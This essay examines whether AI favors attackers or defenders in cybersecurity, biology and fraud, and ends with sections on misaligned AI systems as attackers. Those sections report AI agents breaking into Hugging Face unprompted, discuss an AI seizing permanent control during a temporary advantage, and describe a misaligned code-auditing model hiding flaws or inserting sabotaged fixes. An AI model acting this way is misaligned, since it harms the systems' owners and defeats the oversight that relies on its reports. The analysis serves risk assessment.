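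Slow feedback also hinders attackers, and in this respect biology favors defenders more than software does. A hacker can make hundreds of attempts in a night. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attacker must obtain materials, use special equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from instructions. Each step gives other people a chance to notice. Kapoor and Narayanan propose better screening of orders for synthetic biology products, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts look for gaps in these controls. In such tests, defenders can use the attacker's tool after all, because they run it against the controls, not people.

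It is uncertain how long these barriers will last. Bostrom warns that restricting materials fails once the ingredients are common. Advances in biotechnology could also make the practical skills less necessary. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own synthesis machines.

The most important difference is how much harm a single success can do. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. If better defenses cut each attempt's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one success falls to about 10 percent. For ordinary cybercrime, that would be a large improvement, because losses would fall by nine tenths and most victims can recover. But if one success could kill millions of people, a 10 percent chance would still be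 alarming.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would use such a weapon would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. The number needed could be anywhere from one to a million. If it is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range, halving the number of attackers covers only about a third of one of the six steps, or 5 percent of the range.

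### Fraud and persuasion

Many of the human weaknesses that criminals exploit are useful habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe thieves who used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognize one another by voice, and nobody wants to give that up. A company can protect itself by requiring a second check on large payments, but each company has to adopt the rule and get its staff to follow it.

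Detecting AI-made content is an imperfect remedy. Researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that it could also help detect fake news. But when they discarded the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect until they trained the detector on those too. A detector for faked voices might require monitoring private calls, and it might flag real voices as fake.

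Fraud shows up in bank accounts, so defenders can find out which precautions work. They get much less feedback on persuasion, because a voter can't easily tell whether a fake message changed their mind, and no researcher can check every case.

### What carries over from software

If defenders cope in software, that gives little reason to expect they will cope in biology. Software defenders rely on harmless testing, fixes that are easy to copy and perhaps a limited number of flaws, and biology offers none of these in the same form. Defenders may still succeed in biology, but mainly because attackers there have to get through physical steps that software attackers can skip. Evidence that those steps protect defenders has to come from biology.

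Even if defenders lose in software, where repairs are easiest in Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison, they would not necessarily do worse in fields where repairs are harder, because software is also easy to attack. Attackers can work from another country, retry easily and sell what they steal. If AI led to many more break-ins at companies that are slow to install updates, that would not show that AI helps anyone obtain dangerous biological materials, or that more people want to use them.

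Some findings from software are relevant to other fields because they are more about AI systems and institutions than about code. One is how long a dangerous ability stays restricted. IAPS estimated that Chinese models lag by seven months. If the same lag applied to dangerous biological abilities, defenders would have less time than the fastest vaccine in history took to develop. They would have to use that time for general protections, such as air filtering and checks on DNA orders, because nobody can design a vaccine for a disease they have not identified.

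Others are how often users get past a model's safeguards, and whether governments and companies act on clear warnings. When companies take weeks to fix flaws they know attackers are using, it is reasonable to doubt that institutions will prepare quickly for a threat they have never seen. There is less reason for doubt where a central authority can act for everyone, as health agencies sometimes can.

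### When the attacker is an AI system

In all these cases, AI helps a person who wants to do harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this misuse and distinguishes it from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted. Some of the main fears about advanced AI concern a misaligned system that seizes power for itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that protections against human attackers, such as stronger computer security, would also work against a misaligned AI. They add that defenders have an advantage because they can examine an AI system's internal workings, which is a bit like having a program's source code. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that more research could settle it. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance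 of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the question. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that people can set aside speculative risks and that controlling AI systems is enough without aligning them.

In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argues that records of human conflict offer little reassurance about AI. The stable balance Tabarrok describes depends partly on attackers needing to defend themselves against their own inventions, which an AI system might not need to do. An airborne poison, for example, would threaten people but not machines. O'Keefe also argues that a temporary advantage is enough if the attacker can use it to take permanent control. Many states have conquered others during a period of superiority, and the conquered did not benefit when the balance later shifted back.

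The common forecast that AI will favor attackers for a few years and defenders afterwards is fairly hopeful when the attackers are criminals, because their victims can usually recover and improve their defenses. But an AI system capable of taking control could do so during those first few years, and the defenders' later advantage would then come too late.

O'Keefe's other evidence is more open to dispute. He argues that the deadliest wars since 1600 have killed a growing share of the world's people, which suggests that weapons are becoming more destructive. A commenter replied that the trend may only reflect wars involving more of the world. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the British population but barely affected the world total, whereas the two world wars involved much of the planet at once.

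In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face without any criminal directing them. Statistics on human crime are of very little help in predicting how often such break-ins will happen. The number of flaws that attackers use depends on what criminals and spies want, how many of them there are and how much they fear arrest. An AI agent may have no use for money, cannot go to prison, and can run in as many copies as its computers allow. A ransomware total would not include a break-in with no ransom demand, however serious it was.

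Official records may miss such cases too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that European rules on reporting serious incidents have important gaps. It mentions a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in Ruby, and a June breach of an Australian government health website, both of which came to light only later.

Figures about the targets are more useful than figures about the criminals, because a flaw that a company leaves unpatched for 43 days is open to any intruder, human or AI. The UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks also measure how far an agent can get without a person's help. They do not show whether the agent would choose to attack, because the institute tells it to.

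The defender's own tools create another problem, which crime figures cannot show. The search model assumes that attackers and defenders have separate tools. But if a company used a misaligned AI model to search its code, the AI could report some flaws and leave out others, and the company could not tell from the report alone. The AI could also propose a fix that introduced a new flaw, as one AI-written fix for curl would have done by mistake. Searching the same code with models from different developers, and having people review the fixes, would make both kinds of sabotage harder. This protection would be weaker if the models had learned to hide the same things.
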